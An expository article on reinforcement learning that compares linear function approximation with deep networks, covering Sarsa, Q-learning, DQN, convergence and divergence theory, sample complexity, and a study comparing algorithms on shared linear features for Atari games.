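# Linear function approximation and deep networks in reinforcement learning

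## How a reinforcement learning agent estimates values, with and without a deep network

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts, receives a number as reward, and adjusts, without being given the correct answers. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, video games and robots. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a field that now also includes training language models on human feedback and training reasoning models.

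Almost all reinforcement learning agents estimate how much reward a situation or an action will bring. Most problems have too many situations to list, so the agent needs a formula with adjustable weights, which researchers call function approximation. The formula can be a weighted sum of features designed in advance, or it can be a deep network, a neural network with several layers that learns its own features. The weighted sum is older. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto write that the earliest example they know of is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

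### Rewards, returns and action values

At time step t the agent receives a state S_t, which describes its situation, and chooses an action A_t. One step later it receives a reward R_{t+1} and a new state S_{t+1}. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99 and almost nothing at γ = 0.9.

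A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. The action value q_π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It can differ a good deal from the immediate reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9 and receives a reward of −1 when it bumps into the edge. In one square, any action earns a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the bottom row, where it will probably bump into the edge, so the square's value is only 8.8. In another square, any action earns 5 and moves the agent somewhere safer, and the value is 5.3.

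An agent that knows the action values of the best policy can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value. While it is still learning, it also has to try other actions, so many agents are ε-greedy, which means they act at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

For a small grid, the agent can keep a table of values with one entry for each pair of state and action. An Atari 2600 games console has 1,024 bits of working memory, so a game could in principle be in any of 2^1024 states, a number with 309 digits. No table could hold that many entries, and no agent would visit more than a tiny fraction of them. The agent can instead estimate values with a formula that has fewer weights than there are states. Adjusting the weights after one experience also changes the estimates for similar states, so the agent doesn't need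 to visit every state. The features determine which states count as similar.

### Fixed features and learned features

A feature is a number that the agent computes from its observation, for instance 1 if a red pixel lies in a given part of the screen and 0 if not. A linear method multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + θ₂φ₂(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a)

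Here φ(s,a) is the list of d features and θ is the list of d weights. Sutton and Barto now write x for the features and w for the weights. The value estimate is linear in the weights, but the features can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the raw input.

A pole balancing on a cart can be described by its angle s₁ and angular velocity s₂, each scaled to run from −1 to +1. A pole that leans right is about to fall if it is swinging right, but is righting itself if it is swinging left. No choice of weights on the features 1, s₁ and s₂ can capture this, because the estimates for the two bad extremes, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same sum as those for the two good extremes, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sums are 2θ₁, where θ₁ is the weight on the constant feature. Sutton and Barto add the product s₁s₂ as a fourth feature. A negative weight on it lowers the estimate when the pole is falling and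 raises it when the pole is righting itself, and the estimate is still a weighted sum. But the number of such features grows quickly with the number of state variables. If each of k variables can appear with any power up to n, there are (n + 1)^k features, or 59,049 for ten variables with powers up to 2.

With a deep network, the designer doesn't have to design features by hand. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual argument for this approach, which is that extracting features from rich sensory data by hand is hard, and end-to-end training learns the features together with the mapping from features to actions.

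The best-known example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which DeepMind presented in 2013 and enlarged in 2015. The 2015 version takes in the last four screens of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It needs several because a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving. Three convolutional layers then apply small filters across the whole image: 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3. A further layer turns their output into 512 numbers, and the last layer produces one value for each action.

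That last layer is a weighted sum. If h(s) stands for the 512 numbers, then

Q(s,a) = w_a·h(s) + b_a

with 512 weights w_a and one constant b_a for each action. This fits the linear form exactly: let φ(s,a) hold h(s) and a 1 in the positions that belong to action a, and zeros everywhere else. In a game with 18 actions the last layer has 9,234 adjustable numbers out of about 1.69 million in the whole network, or roughly half a percent. The rest of them compute the features. Freeze those and DQN becomes a linear method. So both kinds of agent end in a weighted sum, and they differ in whether the features stay fixed or change during training.

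### Where the targets come from

To correct an estimate, the agent needs a target to move it towards. Monte Carlo methods wait until the game ends and use the actual return as the target. Bootstrapping methods can update the estimate before the game ends. Since G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}, they replace the unknown G_{t+1} with the agent's own estimate of the next state's value.

Monte Carlo and bootstrapping methods can produce different values from the same data. Sutton and Barto imagine eight short episodes with two states, A and B, and no discounting. One episode starts in A, moves to B with reward 0 and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Trained to convergence on these episodes, both methods value B at 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B ended with reward 1. The Monte Carlo method values A at 0, because the only episode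 that visited A had a total reward of 0. The bootstrapping method values A at 3/4, because A led to B with reward 0 and B is worth 3/4. The Monte Carlo value fits the past data perfectly, but if the rewards after B don't depend on how the agent got there, the bootstrapped value will probably predict new episodes better.

Two bootstrapping methods recur throughout this subject. Both compute an error δ, the gap between target and estimate, and add a fraction α of it to the estimate. For Sarsa the error is

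δ = R_{t+1} + γQ(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) − Q(S_t, A_t)

and for Q-learning it is

δ = R_{t+1} + γ max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) − Q(S_t, A_t)

Sarsa is named after the five items it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. It is on-policy, meaning that it learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including any random moves. Q-learning is off-policy, so it learns the values of the best policy it can find, even if the agent is following a different one.

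Q-learning and Sarsa learn different routes across a grid with a cliff along one side. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start, and it moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so the agent occasionally falls. Sarsa's estimates take the random moves into account, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward while learning. If the agent gradually stops making random moves, both methods arrive at the shortest route.

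Many linear agents use Sarsa(λ), an extension of Sarsa that spreads each correction back over the value estimates for recent steps. The parameter λ sets how fast the correction fades over earlier steps. At λ = 0, only the estimate for the latest step changes.

### One update in numbers

With a linear method, an update changes each weight in proportion to its feature:

θ ← θ + αδφ(s,a)

The textbook section on this update in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, *SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, also builds its features from the state and the action together, and the example here does the same. Suppose an agent plays a shooting game with two actions, fire and move left, and three binary features:

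- φ₁ = 1 if a target is overhead and the action is fire
- φ₂ = 1 if a bomb is overhead and the action is fire
- φ₃ = 1 if a bomb is overhead and the action is move left

The weights are θ = (2, −1, 0.5), with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. A target and a bomb are both overhead, and the agent fires. The features are (1, 1, 0), so the estimate is 2 − 1 = 1. The shot scores 1 point and the target disappears, but the bomb remains. The agent chooses its next action at random, and it is fire again. That choice has features (0, 1, 0) and an estimated value of −1.

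Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, so δ = 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The two active weights each fall by 0.09, giving θ = (1.91, −1.09, 0.5), and the estimate for the first shot drops from 1 to 0.82. Q-learning would have used the better of the two next actions, moving left, which has an estimated value of 0.5. Its target would have been 1.45 and its error +0.45, so it would have raised the same two weights.

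The update also lowers the value of firing at a target with no bomb around from 2 to 1.91, although the agent has just learned nothing about that situation. The second shot shares φ₂ with the first, so its value falls from −1 to −1.09, and recalculating the update target would now give 0.019 instead of 0.1. The update rule ignores this change in its target, which is why Sutton and Barto call such methods "semi-gradient". Convergence theory deals with whether the estimates eventually settle or diverge.

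With two features active, the estimate closed a fifth of the gap, even though the step size α was only a tenth. Designers therefore often divide α by the number of active features.

A network follows the same rule with φ(s,a) replaced by the gradient, a list of how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. In the linear case, the gradient is the feature list. In a network, backpropagation computes it layer by layer. Consider a network with one hidden unit, h = max(0, u·x), and one output weight v, so that Q = vh. With the same input x = (1, 1, 0), u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and v = 1, both h and Q equal 1, as before. With the same error of −0.9, v falls to 0.91, just as it would in a linear method with the single feature h. But the first two entries of u also fall, to 0.41, so h drops to 0.82 and the new estimate is 0.91 × 0.82, about 0.75. The change in u also changes h in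 other states, including ones for which v was already well adjusted.

DQN uses Q-learning with two additions to limit these effects. The first is a replay memory. Consecutive screens look nearly alike, and training on them in order would skew the network towards the agent's current situation. DQN instead stores the latest million transitions and trains on random batches of 32. Older policies produced much of that data, so the learning method has to be off-policy. The second addition is a target network, a copy of the weights that supplies the max term in the target and is refreshed only once every 10,000 updates. Neither addition requires a deep network, so a comparison between DQN and linear Sarsa(λ) reflects differences in learning procedure as well as in features.

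### The two main test beds

Most of the evidence on Atari games comes from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built around an emulator of the console (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The agent receives screens 210 pixels high and 160 wide in 128 colours, and has 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in score. Games run at 60 frames a second in real time, but the emulator can run them at up to 6,000.

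Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, so they tuned their methods on five games and ran them on 50 others. Their first learning agents used linear Sarsa(λ) with several feature sets, one of which recorded only the colours present in each tile of the screen. In 40 of the 55 games, learning agents beat simple baselines such as random play or holding down one button.

The other common test bed is a family of simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa introduced in 2012. In typical tasks, a one-legged hopper or a humanoid must move forward as fast as possible, with a small penalty for effort. In the standard version, the hopper's observation is 11 numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and its action is three motor torques. The humanoid's observation is 376 numbers and its action is 17 torques. Torques vary continuously,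 so the agent cannot compare all its actions one by one, and researchers usually train the policy directly. A linear policy multiplies the observation by a table of weights, which has 33 entries for the hopper. Linear methods have much better inputs here than on Atari, because joint angles, unlike single pixels, are already meaningful features.

### Expression, training and cost

When a deep agent outscores a linear one, there are several possible reasons, and comparisons often run them together.

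A method's representational power is the set of functions it can express with some choice of weights, whether or not training finds them. The pole balancer with features 1, s₁ and s₂ cannot express a good solution, so no amount of training will produce one.

The values an agent learns depend on its learning rule as well as on what its value function can express. In the cliff-walking task, Sarsa and Q-learning both used a full table, which can express any set of action values, but they settled on different routes because their learning rules differed. When an agent performs poorly, we often cannot tell from scores alone whether training failed or the value function could not express a better solution. In the game Asterix, the best of Bellemare and colleagues' linear learners averaged 987 points, while UCT, a search method that used the emulator to look ahead, reached 290,700. Far better play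 was possible, but the linear features may have been unable to express it, or Sarsa(λ) may have failed to find it.

The methods also differ in how much data and computation they need. UCT took about 15 seconds to choose each action in a game that called for 12 actions a second. Sutton and Barto note that linear methods can be very efficient in both data and computation if the features suit the task. With binary features, an estimate is the sum of the active features' weights, whereas one pass through DQN's network takes over nine million multiplications. Bellemare and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes of up to 18,000 frames, or at most 90 million frames, while DeepMind trained DQN on about 200 million frames per game in 2015. Even with equal numbers of frames, it would be unclear whether the comparison was fair, since a linear agent that needs little computation could process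 many more frames in the same computing time.

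## What theory says about linear and deep approximators

A linear method can express a value function only if that function equals a weighted sum of the method's features. Suppose a screen has two tiles, and let the features x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the corresponding tile is occupied and 0 if it is empty. Suppose also that the true value is 1 if exactly one tile is occupied and 0 otherwise.

The estimate θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ cannot match these values, for the same reason that the pole balancer needed a product feature. If all four cases are equally common, the squared error is smallest when θ₀ = 0.5 and θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, which gives an estimate of 0.5 in every case.

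Adding the product x₁x₂ solves the problem here too. With a weight of −2 on it, the estimate x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is exact:

| x₁ | x₂ | True value | Best sum over the tiles | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A designer who doesn't know which pairs matter has to include all of them. A screen of 14 by 16 tiles has 224 tiles, 24,976 pairs and about 1.8 million triples. If each tile can show any of 128 colours, there are 28,672 combinations of tile and colour, and about 411 million pairs of those. The agent learns each weight from experience, so it learns nothing about a pair that never appears on the screen.

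A network can build the combination itself. Two hidden units are enough for the two tiles:

V = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The saving grows with the number of tiles. Suppose the value is 1 if an odd number of 20 tiles are occupied, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of products then needs every possible product of tiles, 1,048,575 in all, while a network needs 20 hidden units with 440 parameters in total. A single fixed feature that records whether the count is odd would represent the value with one weight. The network's advantage is that nobody has to know about this feature in advance, provided that training finds it.

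### How large the network has to be

The odd-count example is artificial, and a more useful result would cover the value functions of whole classes of problems. Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025), in *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, proved one. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Its optimal action values q* solve the Bellman equation:

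q*(s,a) = expected value of [R + γ max_b q*(S′,b)]

where R is the reward and S′ the next state. If a state consists of d numbers, a table that divides each number into ten intervals has 10^d entries for each action. Jentzen and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a network can approximate q* to within an average error ε using at most c·d^c·ε^(−c) parameters, where the constant c does not depend on d or ε. So the size grows as a power of d, while the table grows exponentially.

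The theorem requires that networks of similarly modest size can approximate the rewards and the transitions. It also requires that one step multiply the distance between two states by at most some factor below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. Many games break this second condition, since a ball that just hits the paddle and one that just misses it soon lead to very different screens. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and training might not find it.

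Problems outside these conditions can have simple rules and very complicated optimal values. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed one in which the state is a single number s between 0 and 1. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. The two actions move the state as follows:

- action 0 leads to 2s
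- action 1 leads to 2s + 2^(−H)

In both cases the agent drops the whole-number part of the result. The reward is 1 if s is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for action 1.

In binary, doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left, and the reward is the first digit. When H = 4, the shift makes the fifth digit of s the fourth digit of the new state, and three steps later it reaches the front and determines the reward. Action 1 adds 1/16, which flips that digit. So the agent should choose action 1 if the fifth digit is 0, and action 0 if it is 1.

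This rule is short, and the transitions for each action have at most three straight pieces, but the best action alternates over 2^(H+1) intervals as s rises from 0 to 1. That is 32 intervals for H = 4 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for H = 100, which corresponds to γ = 0.99. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy earning at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A network with a fixed number of layers can produce that many only if its width grows faster than any power of H. Each extra layer can multiply the number of pieces, so the proof leaves open whether a network that gets deeper as H grows would do better.

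The result does not contradict that of Jentzen and colleagues. Doubling s doubles the distance between nearby states, and their theorem does not cover growth that fast at any γ above 1/2. Jentzen and colleagues also hold γ fixed while the number of state variables grows, whereas Dong and colleagues keep one variable and let the horizon grow.

A linear method would work here if it were given the right digit as a feature, because the optimal policy depends only on that digit. So the example doesn't favour linear or deep methods in general, but it does show that an agent may need more than a value function of moderate size. Dong and colleagues found that looking k steps ahead with the transition rules before applying a simple value estimate produces a policy with about 2^k times as many pieces. They also trained deep agents, including DQN, on problems of this sort, and the agents fell short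 of the optimal reward even with ample data. The theorem predicts this shortfall, but poor training could also have caused it.

### Learning the values of a fixed policy

An approximator that can represent the right values is of little use if the learning rule doesn't converge to them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, most research focused for some time on linear methods because they had better convergence guarantees. DQN's success then led researchers to study experimentally when deep agents converge.

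*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) provides the main guarantee. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value V(s) of each state under a fixed policy by bootstrapping. Its error is δ = R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t), and TD(λ) spreads each correction over recent steps, as Sarsa(λ) does.

A shorter companion paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, lists the conditions for problems with finitely many states. The policy must keep visiting every state, with long-run frequencies that don't depend on where it started. No feature may be a weighted sum of the others. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. The weights then converge with probability 1, and the final estimate satisfies

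error of the final estimate ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error possible with these features

Both errors are root-mean-square errors, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. If the features can express the true values exactly, the smallest possible error is zero and TD(λ) converges to those values for any λ.

The proof combines two facts about this way of measuring error. Replacing two value estimates with their bootstrapped targets shrinks the distance between them by at least a factor of γ. Fitting the features to those targets as closely as possible cannot increase the distance. Together the two operations always bring estimates closer, so they leave exactly one estimate unchanged, and TD moves towards it on average. Both facts depend on weighting the states by how often the policy visits them.

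The factor can be large. A footnote in the 1997 paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter one, (1 − λγ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)). At γ = 0.99 the two compare as follows:

| λ | Original factor | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the best weighted sum is off by 0.1 points, TD(0)'s error can be at most 10 points under the original bound and 0.71 under the tighter one. These are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller. The bounds are lowest when λ is close to 1, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that in experiments smaller values often made learning considerably faster.

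Their theorem covers an agent that evaluates one fixed policy. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that is also trying to improve, because that agent changes its policy whenever its estimates change.

### How estimates diverge

The weighting by visits matters even in a problem with two states. In an example from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is zero and γ is 0.99, so all true values are zero. The method has one feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Its estimates are therefore θ and 2θ, which match the true values exactly when the weight θ is 0.

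If θ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, an update in state 1 has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and an error of 0.98, so it raises θ to 1.098. An update in state 2 has a target of 0.99 × 2θ, just below the current estimate of 2θ, so it lowers θ by only 0.4%. If the agent learns equally often from both states, θ grows by about 9% with each pair of updates and exceeds 7,000 after 100 pairs.

An agent that followed the process would soon be in state 2 for good, and θ would shrink to zero. Very little off-policy data is enough to prevent this, because θ grows on average if more than about 4% of the updates come from state 1. If the agent instead recomputes θ from scratch each time, choosing the weight with the smallest squared error over the two targets, θ still grows by a factor of 1.188 with each fit.

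Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any way of sampling states that doesn't match how often the policy visits them in the long run, TD(0) diverges on some problem with some set of features.

Leemon Baird had published a similar example for Q-learning in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star of six states, in which the five outer states all lead to the inner one under the policy the agent is learning about. But the training data include all six states equally often, and the weights of a linear method grow without limit. Baird's remedy, the residual gradient method, adjusts the weights to reduce the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and it converges, but to a different solution.

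Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". The survey adds that any two of the three are safe together. This holds for linear TD under the conditions above but not for function approximation in general, because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also gave an example of on-policy TD that diverges with a non-linear approximator.

Their example has three states, zero rewards and one adjustable number. Each value of that number gives three estimates, which we can plot as a point in space. As the number increases, the point spirals outwards from the true values at the centre. For any point on the spiral, the bootstrapped target is closer to the centre but rotated around it, and the point on the spiral nearest to that target is further out than the starting point. Each update therefore moves the estimates outwards, and both the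 number and the estimates go to infinity.

A linear method cannot diverge this way on-policy, because the estimates it can express form a flat surface. But Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their example "somewhat contrived" and did not know whether ordinary neural networks could diverge in the same way. On-policy bootstrapping with a network can work well, as it did for Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which learned from games against itself.

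### Linear Q-learning and the choice of policy

Q-learning is harder to analyse than TD because its target contains a maximum over actions. Whenever the weights change, a different action may have the highest estimated value, and the agent then evaluates a different policy. Linear Q-learning has diverged on some Atari games as well as in constructed examples.

Divergence sometimes results only from a large step size. In *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lee and Lim (2026) give an example with one state, one action and zero reward. The feature equals 10, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. Each update multiplies the weight by 1 − 50 + 45 = −4, so the weight diverges. A smaller step size would prevent this.

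A more serious problem, which Lee and Lim point out, is that linear Q-learning may have no solution to converge to. It may also have several. A solution here is a set of weights that stays the same when we recompute the targets and refit the weights to them. Lee and Lim also give a sufficient condition for convergence. Each update multiplies the remaining error by one of a family of matrices, depending on which actions currently look best. If no sequence of these matrices can make errors grow in the long run, there is exactly one solution and the average update converges to it.

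With some features, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation brings any two sets of action values closer together, measured by their largest difference in any state. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) explains that fitting arbitrary features can undo this, as the factor of 1.188 did in the two-state example. If a method instead groups states together and gives each group the average of its members' targets, the largest difference cannot grow. The paper extends this older idea to a broad class of features and applies it to the last layer of a network whose other layers are frozen. The method converges to a unique solution, and its distance from the optimal values depends on what the features can express.

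Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights in ordinary linear Q-learning stay within a fixed bound, whatever the features, if the agent follows a particular kind of policy. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, determined how quickly the weights come within a bound. In both papers, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(κQ(s,a)), which favors actions with higher estimated values. Once the weights are large, κ is inversely proportional to their size, which keeps the policy from changing abruptly.

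For small ε and large κ, the agent mostly takes the actions it currently considers best. Q-learning's targets use those same actions, so the data are nearly on-policy. This is why the result doesn't contradict Baird's example, where the data came from a fixed and quite different source. But Liu and colleagues prove only that the weights end up in a bounded region, where they may keep moving. They show that Q-learning with a table does converge to the optimal values.

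*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) shows that Q-learning can end up near a wrong solution even when its features can represent the optimal action-value function exactly. The example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, and the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. One of the two features is the optimal action-value function itself, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right. But if the agent mostly takes the actions it considers best, there is a second, wrong solution close to (0, 1). Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times from a starting point between the two solutions, and about half the runs ended near each. Starting from the second state, the policy at the wrong solution has a total discounted cost of 3.68, compared with 1.92 for the best policy.

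Purely random actions would have avoided the false solution in this case. But in another of Mehta and Meyn's examples, which has a single feature, random actions leave some settings with no solution, and in others the weight can grow without bound. No simple rule about exploration is therefore safe for every problem. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

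Changing the algorithm can also make linear Q-learning stable. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version that uses a target network, as DQN does, and caps estimates that become too large. Apart from the error due to the features, it comes within ε of the optimal values after a number of samples roughly proportional to 1/ε².

Less is known about linear Sarsa, whose weights can "chatter", moving back and forth between policies without settling. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents new convergence results for linear Q-learning that may also help explain this behaviour.

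### How much data a linear form saves

An agent can need a lot of data even when the optimal values are a weighted sum of its d features and it has only d weights to learn. According to Dong and colleagues, Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that the number of samples can grow exponentially if the features fit the values with a small error in every state.

We can see why in a tree where the agent goes left or right 30 times and reaches one of about 1.07 billion endings, only one of which pays a reward of 1. We give each choice at each level its own vector of about 8,400 random numbers, scaled to length 1. Random vectors with this many entries are almost perpendicular, so we can choose them such that the dot product of any two different vectors from the same level is between −0.1 and 0.1. If the weights at each level equal the vector for the choice that leads to the reward, the estimate is 1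 for that choice and within 0.1 of zero for every other choice at that level.

The optimal values are therefore almost linear in 8,400 features, but the features don't indicate where the reward is. Each failed attempt rules out only one ending, so the agent needs about half a billion attempts on average. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that the number of simulator queries needed can still grow exponentially even if the optimal action values are exactly linear in known features.

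An agent can learn efficiently under a stronger assumption, which Jin and colleagues studied in 2019. In a linear MDP, the rewards and the transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give the definition:

R(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′)

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and θ and μ(s′) are lists of d unknown numbers. Both may change from one time step to the next, and there is a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Let V(s′) be any estimate of the value of the next state. The target for an action is then

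R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) = φ(s,a)·[θ + Σ μ(s′)V(s′)]

where the sums run over all possible next states. The bracket does not depend on s or a, so the target is a weighted sum of the features whatever V is. It follows that the action values of every policy are linear, including those of the best one.

This also makes exploration possible. An agent can explore efficiently by adding a bonus to the values of actions it has little data on, as Jin and colleagues' algorithm does. The bonus isn't linear in the features, so the new estimates may not be either. In a linear MDP this does no harm, because the next round of targets is linear again. Eaton and colleagues note that, for this reason, their own algorithms need more than the assumption that each policy's values are linear.

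In the tree, the transitions are not linear in the random features, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In a linear MDP, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, the number of steps and the required accuracy. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Asad and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the best possible return. The number of episodes it needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε² if it reuses old data and 1/ε⁴ if it uses only fresh data. Halving ε therefore requires about 4 times as many episodes with reused data and 16 times as many with only fresh data.

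The assumption is very demanding for a video game. In a game without randomness, each action in each state leads to one next state. A linear MDP with d features can have at most d different next states of this kind, because distributions that put all their probability on different states are never weighted sums of each other. An exact description of such a game would therefore need at least as many features as there are states to move to, which is no better than a table. An approximate description might need far fewer, but the guarantee would then have to allow for the error. Lin and colleagues extended their algorithm to Atari games and found that it performed about as well as DQN and PPO, a widely used method that trains the policy directly. This result does not show that Atari games are close to linear MDPs.

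### Where good features would come from

Some theory about networks is really theory about linear methods with a great many features. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, analyse a very wide network with one hidden layer. They approximate its output f(s;W) by

f(s;W₀) + ∇f(s;W₀)·(W − W₀)

where W₀ holds the random initial weights and ∇f(s;W₀) is the gradient at the start of training. The gradient acts as a fixed list of features, and the policy is linear in the weights. This makes proofs easier, but it leaves out the main reason for using a deep network, which is that its features improve during training.

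Tiwari and colleagues use the approximation to study which states an agent can reach through training. In deterministic problems that meet certain further conditions, these states lie on a surface whose dimension grows at most linearly with the number of action variables, however long the observation is. Measurements on four MuJoCo tasks agreed with this bound. The bound suggests that a fairly small set of features might describe a simulated robot well. But the surface can be curved, and the optimal values or actions on it need not be linear in the joint angles.

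A perfect feature always exists in principle, because a linear method could use the optimal action-value function itself as its only feature, with a weight of 1. Nobody can compute that feature without first solving the game, so in practice people need to design features that take little compute and come close enough. The theorems do not establish whether this is possible for any particular game. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound is a multiple of the smallest error that the features allow, and for a game like Asterix nobody knows that error in advance, so researchers have to build features and test them.

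## Comparing learning algorithms that share the same linear features

How well a linear agent plays depends on both its features and its learning algorithm, so measuring the effect of one requires holding the other fixed. Bellemare and colleagues compared feature sets using Sarsa(λ) throughout, and their best set scored significantly higher than their worst in 48 games and significantly lower in 5. *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Defazio and Graepel, 2014) instead held the features fixed and varied the algorithm.

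The comparison covered six algorithms on 55 Atari games, with five trials of each algorithm on each game. Each trial consisted of 5,000 training episodes followed by 500 test episodes. Since all six algorithms learned linear functions of the same features, differences in score could not come from differences in representational power.

### The screen encoding

The agents used a simplified version of a feature set that Bellemare and colleagues called Basic. The program removes the static background from each screen and divides the rest into 14 rows of 16 tiles. Defazio and Graepel used the 8 colours of SECAM, a standard for early European television sets, instead of Basic's 128. Each tile has one binary feature for each colour, which gives 14 × 16 × 8 = 1,792 features.

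The agent also has to tell its 18 actions apart, so its feature list φ(s,a) contains the 1,792 screen features followed by 18 blocks of the same size, one for each action. The block for action a repeats the screen features, and the other 17 contain zeros. With one constant feature, the list has 19 × 1,792 + 1 = 34,049 entries, each with its own weight. The first 1,792 features add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't affect which action looks best, but they let the agent learn from any action how good a screen is in general.

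The encoding has no features for combinations of tiles, so an agent can't learn that a red object is dangerous only when it is directly above the player's ship, wherever the ship is. The features also don't capture movement, because they describe only the current screen.

### What equal footing isolates

Defazio and Graepel describe the six algorithms as "on equal footing" in representational power. Every agent chooses its actions by comparing weighted sums of the same features, so they can all express the same greedy policies. If one agent scores higher, the reason must be what it estimates, how it corrects those estimates, its settings, how the researchers tested it, or luck.

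Even with the same features, learning can be harder for some algorithms than for others, because the six agents don't all estimate the same quantity and the features may fit one quantity better than another. For example, the time until the next reward might depend mostly on how close the nearest target is, while the total future reward also depends on dangers further away. The smallest error that the features allow would then differ between agents that estimate these two quantities.

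Weak features can also hide differences between algorithms. If no policy that the features can express scores more than 1,000 points in some game, an excellent algorithm and a fairly good one may both score near 1,000, and the difference between them would show only with better features.

Researchers can give two deep learning agents the same network architecture. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), a Q-learning agent and a Sarsa agent use the same architecture of three convolutional layers, with λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99. They have the same representational power, but each trains its own features, so their last layers soon receive different inputs. In a linear comparison, the features never change, so any difference between the algorithms must arise in the weighted sum of those features.

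### The cost of anything more than a weighted sum

Defazio and Graepel say that they used only linear methods for partly computational and partly pragmatic reasons. The emulator alone ran at about 7,200 frames a second on their machine. Communication with a separate Python program slowed this to about 1,000 actions a second, or 200 once each action lasted five frames, and the agent's own calculations reduced it to about 130. Although this is still about 11 times faster than real time, training one agent on one game usually took one to three days. At that rate, all the runs in the study would take 4 to 13 years on a single machine.

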